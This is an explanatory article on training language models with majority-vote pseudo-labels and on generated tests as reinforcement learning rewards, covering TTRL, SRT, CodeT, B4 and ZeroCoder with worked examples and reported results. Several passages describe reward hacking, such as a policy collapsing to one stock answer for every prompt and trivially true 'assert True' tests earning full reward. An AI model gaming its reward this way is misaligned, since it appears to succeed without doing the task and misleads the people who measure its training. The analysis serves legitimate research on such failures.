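# Majority consensus among sampled solutions as a reward for reinforcement learning

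## Agreement between samples, and what changes when it becomes a reward

Majority consensus is a way to train a language model on problems for which nobody has supplied the correct answers. The trainer samples many solutions to one problem, finds the final answer that most of them reach, and rewards the solutions that reach it. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so for code the trainer compares which generated tests the programs pass or which outputs they produce. The method relies on an answer shared by several attempts being more likely to be right than the answer of a single attempt, because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Whether the method works depends on how far this holds, and on whether it still holds once the model trains on its own agreement.

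A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling tokens one at a time from these probabilities produces a response, and repeating the process usually produces a different one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a *rollout* is one complete response sampled from it during training.

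### One step with a correct answer

Consensus training modifies an established method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in that method as coming from a check against *ground truth*, which is a correct answer or a trusted test suite from outside the model.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The trainer has the correct answer, 24. The policy produces eight rollouts, each containing its working and a final answer. The final answers are 24, 24, 24, 12, 12, 18, 20 and 30. A short program extracts each answer, compares it with 24, and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

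Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The score is the *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, while $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts in the group. In the example the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a muddled derivation that happens to reach 24 is reinforced as much as a clean one.

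The trainer updates the model's parameters with a gradient step, which is restrained in two ways. First, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. Second, a penalty discourages drift from a reference policy, often the model as it was before training. The trainer then repeats the process with new prompts and fresh rollouts from the updated policy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports one such run, which used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, over 10,400 steps, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

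A group in which every rollout has the same reward provides no training signal, because every reward equals the group's mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

The same eight rollouts serve to define two standard measures. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled response is correct, here estimated at 3/8. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, and average over problems:

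$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n=8$, $c=3$ and $k=2$, this gives 0.64. The shortcut $1-(1-3/8)^2$ gives 0.61, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Pass@k can be high even when the model is unreliable, because someone still has to know which of the $k$ responses is correct.

### Why answers and tests run short

All of this requires a recorded reference answer, here 24. For a hard problem, somebody must first find that answer, and *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking a final answer by hand means working through the solution step by step. According to He and colleagues, reliable labels also become hard to get at any price in fields where models match or surpass the specialists.

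Checking a program requires tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program would produce. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote every problem by hand because their models had trained on public code that contained solutions to many existing exercises. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that scoring by execution depends heavily on the quality of the tests. For example, a program that fails only on an empty list will pass any test suite that doesn't include one.

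The shortage is mostly a prediction about future training, though. To test consensus rewards, researchers usually take problems with known answers and hide the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with 17,398 competition problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which let them compare the vote with true rewards on the same data. But this evidence comes from problems people have already solved. Unsolved problems are probably harder, and the vote may do worse on them.

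### Voting to choose an answer, then to train on it

Majority voting began as a way to pick an answer after sampling. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question, ignored the reasoning in them, and submitted the most common final answer. This procedure, which they named *self-consistency*, raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 74.4%. The model scored 56.5% when it gave a single response built from the most probable token at each position. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer even when they differ, while faulty ones are less likely to reach the same wrong answer.

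Accuracy under this rule is called *maj@n*, where $n$ is the number of sampled answers. "Majority" here means the most common answer, even if it has far fewer than half the votes. In the divisor example, pass@1 is only 3/8, but the vote is correct because 24 is the most common answer. If one of the rollouts that answered 24 had answered 12 instead, the vote would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that majority voting helped little when the model was weak, raising a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave the response, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without), because those probabilities were nearly equal. The useful information was in how often each answer came up. Counting votes also requires a program that can tell whether two answers are the same. *Semantic Voting*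 (2025) observes that this restricts the method to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, went further and used majority answers to select training data. They sampled 32 responses per question from the same 540-billion-parameter model, kept every response that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate those responses. A majority answer used in place of the correct answer is a *pseudo-label*, and it may be wrong. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured with voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They argue that wrong pseudo-labels did limited harm because wrong majorities tended to be small and so contributed few responses to the training data.

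Prasad and colleagues also used the responses that got few votes. For each problem, they paired a response that had the most votes with one that had the fewest, and trained Llama-3 8B to prefer the first, giving more weight to pairs with a wider margin. They did this twice, the second time with votes from the updated model.

| Llama-3 8B on GSM8K | One response | Vote over 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 51.8% |
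| After round 1 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| After round 2 | 63.9% | 71.1% |

The same kind of training with correct answers reached 64.3% for one response, so the votes had almost completely replaced the answers. Prasad and colleagues still used known answers on a separate set of problems to choose which checkpoint to keep. The right-hand column is less encouraging, because single responses improved in round 2 but the vote did not. The share of responses behind the winning answer also grew with each round, which Prasad and colleagues attribute partly to better accuracy and partly to a loss of variety. Responses disagreed so rarely that the researchers had to draw extra samples at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, to find responses to reject.

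They also varied how large a majority a problem needed to enter the training set. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, a threshold of half the votes worked best, giving 17.4% accuracy after one round. Requiring 70% gave cleaner pairs but fewer than 700 of them, and accuracy fell to 14.8%, barely above the 14.5% before training.

### When the vote becomes the reward

A vote that only selects an answer does not change the model. If 12 wins the vote on the divisor problem, the user gets one wrong answer, but the model is still as likely to produce 24 as it was before the vote.

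A *consensus reward* gives each rollout 1 if it agrees with the vote and 0 if it does not, without reference to ground truth. When 24 wins, the rewards and the update are the same as those from the answer file. When 12 wins by three votes to two, rollouts that end in 12 get +1.29 and the correct ones get −0.77. In both cases the update makes the winning answer more likely, so the next vote on that prompt samples from a distribution that favours it more. He et al. call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Huang et al. fixed their pseudo-labels before training and Prasad et al. computed theirs twice, whereas reinforcement learning recomputes them at every step, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

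The main argument for the method also rests on this renewal of the pseudo-labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces test-time reinforcement learning, applies the reward directly to unlabelled test problems. It argues that as the policy improves, it will produce more accurate majority answers, and so better pseudo-labels. The same loop can raise accuracy or entrench an error, depending on which answers are most common at the start.

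Zuo and colleagues track the quality of the signal with two measures. *Label accuracy* is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct, which is simply maj@n on the training problems. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the pseudo-label as they would from the correct answer. The two can lie far apart, as three possible groups for the divisor problem show:

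| Final answers (correct: 24) | Pseudo-label | Rollouts with the right reward |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 12, 12, 18, 20, 30 | 24 | 8 of 8 |
| 12, 12, 12, 24, 24, 18, 20, 30 | 12 | 3 of 8 |
| 12, 12, 15, 16, 18, 20, 30, 36 | 12 | 6 of 8 |

In the last row, the pseudo-label, 12, is wrong. Six of the eight rollouts give other wrong answers and correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 75%. But the two rollouts that end in 12 are the only ones with a positive advantage, at +1.73 each, so the update reinforces a wrong answer despite the high reward accuracy.

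Consider three prompts: the number of divisors of 360 (24), seven times eight (56), and the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 7 (2). If a policy answers "1" to each prompt eight times, every rollout agrees with its group, so all 24 rollouts earn the full reward even though none is correct. A policy that gets every rollout right earns the same total. A policy that is right in five of eight rollouts on each prompt earns only 15 out of 24, less than the policy that always answers "1". Once a group is unanimous, all its advantages are zero, so the consensus reward does not move the policy back towards the correct answer.

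Shafayat and colleagues make the general point that giving the same response to every prompt is an optimal policy under the consensus reward. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which training raises the reward by some means other than doing the task. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because of concerns about reward hacking. Zuo and colleagues suggested that a reward based on votes would mitigate the problem, but Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer and observed reward hacking, which is stronger evidence than the earlier suggestion.

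Two further quantities describe what the policy is doing and need no correct answers. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

The entropy of the final answers in the first row of the table is 2.16 bits. It would be 3 bits if all eight answers were different and 0 if they were identical. Token entropy applies the same formula to the choice of the next token and averages over positions in the text. The two entropies can move in opposite directions, so a reported "entropy" is hard to interpret unless the report specifies which kind it is. After the failure that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same stock answer, so entropy was high over tokens and close to zero over answers.

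*KL divergence* measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of new to old probabilities over responses $y$ that the policy gives to a prompt $x$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and GRPO's drift penalty limits it. Training on correct answers also moves the policy, so a higher value doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the warning sign was a sudden jump in the divergence when accuracy on held-out problems began to fall.

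## Rewarding the most common answer: the procedure and its reported gains

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues released in April 2025, is the plainest way to train on a vote, and later work often uses it as a baseline. One step on one unlabelled test problem goes like this:

1. The policy samples 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
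3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The trainer keeps 32 of the 64 responses. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

Zuo and colleagues ran this loop separately on each benchmark and took a new vote each time a problem came up again. They made 10 passes over MATH-500 (500 competition problems of mixed difficulty), 30 over problems from the AMC, an American competition, and 80 over AIME 2024, which is harder and has only 30 problems. The AIME passes come to about 154,000 sampled responses, half of which were used for updates.

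### Choices inside the loop

Sampling more solutions makes the pseudo-label a more reliable estimate of the policy's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a policy reaches the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, with the rest scattered. The correct answer is then the most common one about 72% of the time with 16 samples, 79% with 32 and 87% with 64. If the two percentages are swapped, the wrong answer is the most common one 87% of the time with 64 samples.

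Training on only 32 of the 64 responses saves computation in the update, though the policy still has to generate all 64. On hard problems, the winning answer may have just two votes out of 64, in which case a random half of the responses contains neither of them about a quarter of the time. Every reward is then 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This probably matters little, because such a small lead is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

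Temperature is harder to set. Zuo and colleagues sampled at 0.6 for most models and at 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and models that had already undergone long reasoning training. They argue that the higher setting helps on difficult benchmarks because more varied responses draw on more of the model's knowledge. Yet in their failed AIME runs, which had a poor temperature or batch size, token entropy stayed high throughout. Training seems to need varied responses early and less varied ones later, and the temperature that achieves this differs between models.

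The published pseudo-code has no explicit rule for ties. It uses a standard Python counting function that picks whichever tied answer came first in the list, so the choice is effectively random. On a hard problem with scattered answers, the pseudo-label may change from one pass to the next because of this tie-breaking alone. A trainer could skip tied problems instead.

The pseudo-code also does not handle responses without a readable answer, such as those where the policy ran out of tokens. This gap could do more damage, because if the extraction program returns the same placeholder for every failure, the failures count as one answer and can win the vote. The update then rewards responses that have no readable answer.

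### Self-Rewarded Training

In May 2025, Shafayat and colleagues closed that gap with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Only rollouts with a parsable answer count toward the majority vote. If a prompt has none, the trainer drops the prompt from the update. Otherwise, an unparsable rollout gets a reward of 0 because it cannot match the majority answer, so the update still discourages responses that never reach an answer.

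Each SRT step samples 32 rollouts at temperature 1.0 for each of 16 prompts. It uses all 32 both to find the majority answer and to train the model. Reinforcement learning with known correct answers usually samples 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt anyway, so the majority vote adds no computation. SRT subtracts a small penalty for drifting from the starting model (a coefficient of 0.001) from the reward, whereas many implementations add it to the loss.

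SRT also computes advantages differently. It uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a variant of the classical policy-gradient method REINFORCE, in which each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the *other* rollouts for the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts. In the divisor example, the three rollouts that match the vote each get 1 − 2/7 = +0.71, and the other five each get −3/7 = −0.43. The corresponding GRPO values were +1.29 and −0.77. Within one group, the two sets of numbers differ only by a positive constant factor.

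The factor changes from group to group, however, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and RLOO does not. In a group of 32 where only two rollouts share the winning answer, GRPO gives each of them +3.87, almost four times the +1.00 that a winner gets when half the group agrees. RLOO gives +0.97 and +0.52 in the same two cases. GRPO therefore reinforces each winning rollout much more strongly when the lead is small. This is useful when the reward marks correct answers, since rare successes should get more weight, but when the reward comes from votes, a small lead also makes the label least trustworthy.

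Shafayat and colleagues say SRT works with any of the common reinforcement learning algorithms, not only RLOO. Zuo and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy curves from GRPO and two alternatives when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500.

### TTRL's results

The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training. Zuo and colleagues estimated it from 16 responses per question. GPQA here means GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

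| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
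| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score rose from 12.9 to 40.2, which Zuo and colleagues describe as a gain of 211%. The test set has 30 problems, so the model solved about eight more. Llama-3.1-8B also more than doubled its AIME score, but it started so low that it gained less than two problems. In three repeat runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this time taking the most probable token at each position, Zuo and colleagues got 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7, a difference of at most one problem.

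GPQA is the weak column. No model gained more than five points there, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the star of the AIME column, lost 1.4.

Results outside the main table are just as uneven. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME, although it gained about ten points on MATH-500. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct moved from 1.9 to 2.5 on AIME. Models that already reasoned well improved much more: Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, rose from 72.5 to 82.5, and DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7 to 69.2. When a model almost never solves a problem, the vote has few correct answers to draw on. Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels can still yield mostly correct rewards when the wrong answers are scattered, but correctly giving wrong answers a reward of 0 doesn't help a model find a right answer it never samples.

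In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reran TTRL with the same 64 votes and 32 training responses and found the same pattern. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B rose from 19.3 to 57.6 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36.3 to 42.3. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 0.0 on AIME 2025 and stayed there. On MATH-500 it reached 52.1, well below the 61.6 that Zuo and colleagues had reported from the same starting score. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the gains to problems the models could already solve.

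Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 on the easiest level but only from 22.3 to 39.2 on the hardest, which they attribute to the model knowing too little about the harder problems. Before training, the model oddly scored lower on the easiest level than on the middle one (36.3). Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and shrank to 624 after training. Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to stop and state its answer.

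### How training can beat the starting model's vote

If training only made each problem's first majority answer more likely, the model would at best always give that answer, and its pass@1 would at most equal the starting model's maj@n. TTRL exceeded this limit. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC problems, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, initial maj@64 was 66.4 and pass@1 after training was 83.4. Even if the trained model solved every problem where the first vote was right, it would still have to average about 51% on the problems where the first vote was wrong.

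The majority vote also improved, with maj@64 on MATH-500 rising from 66.4 to 85.2. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this rise can't be explained by looking at each problem separately. Information must move between problems, which is possible because they all share the same parameters. In the divisor example, suppose 12 leads 24 by 25% to 22%. Updates on other problems then reward careful factorization, and the shares shift to 20% for 12 and 30% for 24. The pseudo-label is now correct, although no update on this problem favoured 24.

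Wilson and colleagues measured the strength of this effect by recording the gradient of every response. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a problem came from that problem's own gradient, and the rest came from the other problems. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but they estimated that the update made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76. The errors from different wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the contributions of the correct labels added up. On held-out problems, wrong majority answers also became correct about three times as often as would be expected from fresh sampling alone.

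This explanation fits large, varied batches better than it fits TTRL on AIME, where the policy is trained on the same 30 problems 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail as a substitute for correct answers when errors accumulate over repeated training on the same prompts. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from updating the pseudo-labels as the policy improves, which was the main argument for using reinforcement learning. Shafayat and colleagues computed labels once from the starting model, kept them fixed, and reached accuracy comparable to SRT's.

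### Comparison with training on correct answers

To measure how much accuracy TTRL loses by training without the true answers, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 again, this time with the test answers as labels. They call this run "RL (leakage)", since training on test answers would be cheating in an ordinary evaluation, and treat it as a practical upper bound. TTRL's accuracy curve came close to it, so majority votes were nearly as good a training signal as the true answers on these 500 problems. This result covers one model on one benchmark, where the model's majority vote was already right on two thirds of the problems before training.

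Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, which it had not trained on. They also compared TTRL with models trained on labelled data. The TTRL model averaged 65.0 across AIME, AMC and MATH-500, against 62.0 for Oat-Zero-7B, which had used 8,900 labelled problems. But the TTRL model had trained on the test questions and Oat-Zero-7B had not, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better.

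SRT gives cleaner evidence, because Shafayat and colleagues kept the training and test problems separate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three datasets, once rewarding the majority answer and once rewarding the correct answer, and measured average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training set was 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, both rewards led to the same peak accuracy within statistical uncertainty. With each of the three datasets, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's.

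The third dataset was DAPO, the harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast with rewards based on votes as with rewards based on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of what training with correct answers eventually reached, and then declined. At 16 prompts a step, that is roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or about half of one pass through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pretraining, behaved similarly. It was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the older AIME problems and declined on DAPO.

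The gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues fit this early match. On five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, updates based on majority votes agreed with updates based on correct answers about as closely as two correct-answer updates on different problems agreed with each other. The small differences still mattered over a whole run, and training with correct answers finished with higher majority accuracy on held-out problems.

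Shafayat and colleagues also applied SRT to the test questions themselves and compared it with voting over the starting model's responses. The gains in majority-vote accuracy over 32 responses (maj@32) were noticeable but fairly small, and larger on bigger test sets. Someone who only needs answers to a fixed list of questions should make this comparison first, because voting requires no training.

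### Which answers can be compared

AIME suits the method well partly because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and integers are easy to compare. Other mathematical answers need some care because the same value can be written in different ways. Suppose eight rollouts end in 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 50%, 2, 2 and 2. If a program compares the answers as text, 2 wins with three votes. If it recognizes equal values, one half wins with five, which changes the label and reverses the sign of every advantage in the group.

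Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but with only a few options, wrong answers are more likely to match, which may be part of the problem on GPQA. *TTRV* extends the idea to models that take both images and text. It rewards outputs according to how often they occur and adds a reward for low entropy over the outputs.

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs because the problem already states the conclusion. Every attempt ends in the same line whether or not the argument holds, so a vote on final lines would be unanimous. Voting doesn't work for essays either, since no two are alike.

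Programs, like essays, vary in their text, but they can be run and compared by their behaviour. In *Majority Voting For Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) run sampled programs on test inputs and take a majority vote over the resulting behaviour. They use the vote both to choose a program and as a reward for training without labels.

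## Rewarding programs that agree with generated tests

When there is no trusted test suite, the model that writes the programs can also write tests by predicting the correct output for each input. These predictions may be wrong, so when a program fails a test, the error may be in the program, the test, or both.

### Dual execution agreement

*CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeT, a method that uses tests like these to choose a program. CodeT runs every sampled program on every generated test and records the outcomes in a table called a *passing matrix*. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. It then submits any program from the top group. The rule is called *dual execution agreement* because a high score requires programs to agree with each other and with the tests.

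Suppose the task is to add the first and last numbers in a list. The model writes six programs and five tests. Programs A and B are correct. Programs C, D and E add up the whole list instead, and F crashes on every input.

| Programs | t1: 2, 3 → 5 | t2: 1, 2, 3 → 4 | t3: 7, 1, 0 → 7 | t4: 1, 2, 3 → 6 | t5: 4, 4, 4 → 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
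| C, D, E | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| F | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The misreading wins by 9 to 6 because the expected outputs of t4 and t5 contain the same mistake as C, D and E. Without those two tests, C, D and E would pass only t1 and score 3, while A and B would still score 6, so the buggy programs would lose despite outnumbering the correct ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it and the reference solution does not. If programs were grouped by their raw outputs, ignoring the expected outputs, the mistakes in t4 and t5 would have no effect, but C, D and E would still win by three votes to two.

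When the same rule is used as a consensus reward, it gives 1 to C, D and E and 0 to A, B and F. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the update discourages the two correct programs just as strongly as the one that crashes.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. Sampling programs and tests separately satisfies the first assumption in a literal sense. But if a problem is easy to misread in one particular way, the same misreading will appear in both the programs and the tests.

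The example is modelled on a real failure. A HumanEval problem refers to the "sum( first index value, last index value)" of an array, and the programs that CodeT ranked first also summed everything in between. Code-cushman-001, one of OpenAI's early Codex models, wrote the programs. On 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote a correct program that missed the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and blame about a fifth on issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and absent import statements, and the rest on the model's failure to understand the task.

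Even so, the rule worked well for selection. With 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem, it raised the HumanEval accuracy of the stronger code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Both factors in the score mattered:

| Ranking rule | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Number of programs in the group | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| Number of tests passed | 29.9% | 58.4% |
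| Both (CodeT) | 44.5% | 65.8% |

Selecting programs only by how many tests they passed made the weaker model perform worse than using no selection. On one problem, 30 programs that mishandled a boundary condition passed 226 tests, while 61 correct programs passed 218. Multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed ranked the correct group first.

The score used in the experiments replaced the number of programs in the main description with its square root. Chen, Zhang and colleagues considered passing more tests to be better evidence than having more programs that behave alike, and the change helped all three Codex models. In the worked example, the correct group now scores 4.2 and the buggy one 5.2, so the buggy group still wins. If the model had written t4 but not t5, however, the groups would tie at 6 under the plain product, while the square-root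 version would favour A and B.

The gains are smaller on recent models. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, applied CodeT to seven models of roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters, with 10 programs per problem. Average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.3% on HumanEval+, which has stricter tests, and from 56.5% to 61.1% on recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Part of the difference comes from having fewer programs to choose from and less room to improve. On HumanEval+, at least one of the 10 programs was correct for only 87% of the problems, so selection could not raise accuracy above that.

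Cho and colleagues also warn that a model that confidently misinterprets a problem can produce many programs with the same wrong behaviour. Their method first discards every program that fails the examples printed in the problem statement. Because these examples don't come from the model, they can rule out programs that agree with one another and pass the model's own tests. In the worked example, a printed example with input 1, 2, 3 and output 4 would eliminate C, D and E. A trainer could apply the same filter before computing a consensus reward, wherever the problem statements contain examples.

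### MaxPass, CodeT and B4

A *selector* is a rule that picks the presumably correct programs from a passing matrix. CodeT is one, and the two others that matter for training are MaxPass and B4.

MaxPass simply picks the programs that pass the most tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such counts favour a correct program over a wrong one. Let $q$ be the share of tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so its average lead per test is

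$$\mu = q(1-a) - (1-q)\,b$$

If $\mu$ is positive, adding tests pushes the chance that the correct program outscores the wrong one towards 1. For program C in the example, $q$ is 3/5, $a$ is 1/3 and $b$ is 1, so $\mu = 0$. The first five programs therefore tie under MaxPass, with three passes each. If the trainer rewards all tied programs, it discourages only F.

$\mu$ can be positive even when most of the tests are wrong, provided that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, took typical values from CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, on HumanEval. Only 30% of its tests were correct, and wrong programs passed 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives $\mu = 0.11$. With eight tests, though, correct programs would lead by less than one test on average, and chance can easily reverse that.

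Chen, Hong and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed set of tests, sampling more programs makes MaxPass worse, because a wrong program eventually passes enough tests by luck. CodeT gets better, but only if correct programs are common enough. Its choice depends on each group's share of all programs multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. As the sample grows, the chance of an error falls to 0 if the correct group has the largest product and rises to 1 if a wrong group does. In the worked example, the products are 1 for A and B and 1.5 for C, D and E, so sampling more programs in the same proportions would make the wrong choice more certain.

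B4 replaces the counting with a Bayesian calculation. For each group, it supposes that these programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the correct tests, and then computes how well this fits the whole matrix:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{score} ={}& B(n_1+1,\; m_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\; m_0-n_0+\beta_0)\\
&\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\; N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\; M-n_y+1)
\end{aligned}
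$$

$B$ is the beta function, a standard integral, and the method is named for its four appearances in the formula. The group contains $n_x$ of the $N$ programs and passes $n_y$ of the $M$ tests. Pairing the programs outside the group with the tests that the group passes gives $m_1$ cells of the matrix, of which $n_1$ are passes. The counts $m_0$ and $n_0$ are the same for the tests that the group fails. The user sets a large $\beta_0$ if they believe that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large $\alpha$ to favour big groups.

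With both numbers at 10, the worked example gives $5.3 \times 10^{-17}$ for A and B and $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ for C, D and E. B4 therefore scores the buggy group higher by a factor of about 240. If A and B were correct, the other programs would have passed wrong tests in six cells out of eight, and B4 assigns a low probability to that. Without t4 and t5, B4 scores A and B higher by a factor of about 200.

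Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When a model misreads a problem, its wrong tests may match exactly what its wrong programs do. The researchers suggest a larger $\beta_0$ for such cases, but this looks like the wrong direction, because a larger value means more confidence that such agreement is rare.

On ordinary problems, B4 does better than the simpler rules. Across five models and three benchmarks, it beat CodeT by a relative 6% to 8% on problems where some but not all programs were correct. Where fewer than half were correct, the advantage was 10% to 12%. These figures exclude problems that the model never solved, which can't be excluded during training without knowing the answers.

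### ZeroCoder

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the three selectors into rewards. The prompt tells a single policy to act as either a *coder*, which writes programs, or a *tester*, which writes Python assertions that each state what a call to the program should return. The tester sees the problem but not the programs.

For each problem, the policy produces eight programs and eight test responses at a temperature of 0.7. The trainer runs every program against every test and passes the resulting matrix to the selector, which stays the same for the whole run. Selected programs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then computes advantages as usual. The trainer updates the coder and tester on alternate steps, because updating both in one step would train the second role on samples from a policy that had already changed.

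To reward the tester, the trainer draws one program at random from the same selected set, treats it as correct, and checks whether the test agrees with it. On its own, this check gives the full reward to a test that is always true, such as `assert True`, because it agrees with every program. If all the tests are like that, every program passes all of them, the selector puts the programs in one group, and the coder's advantages are all zero.

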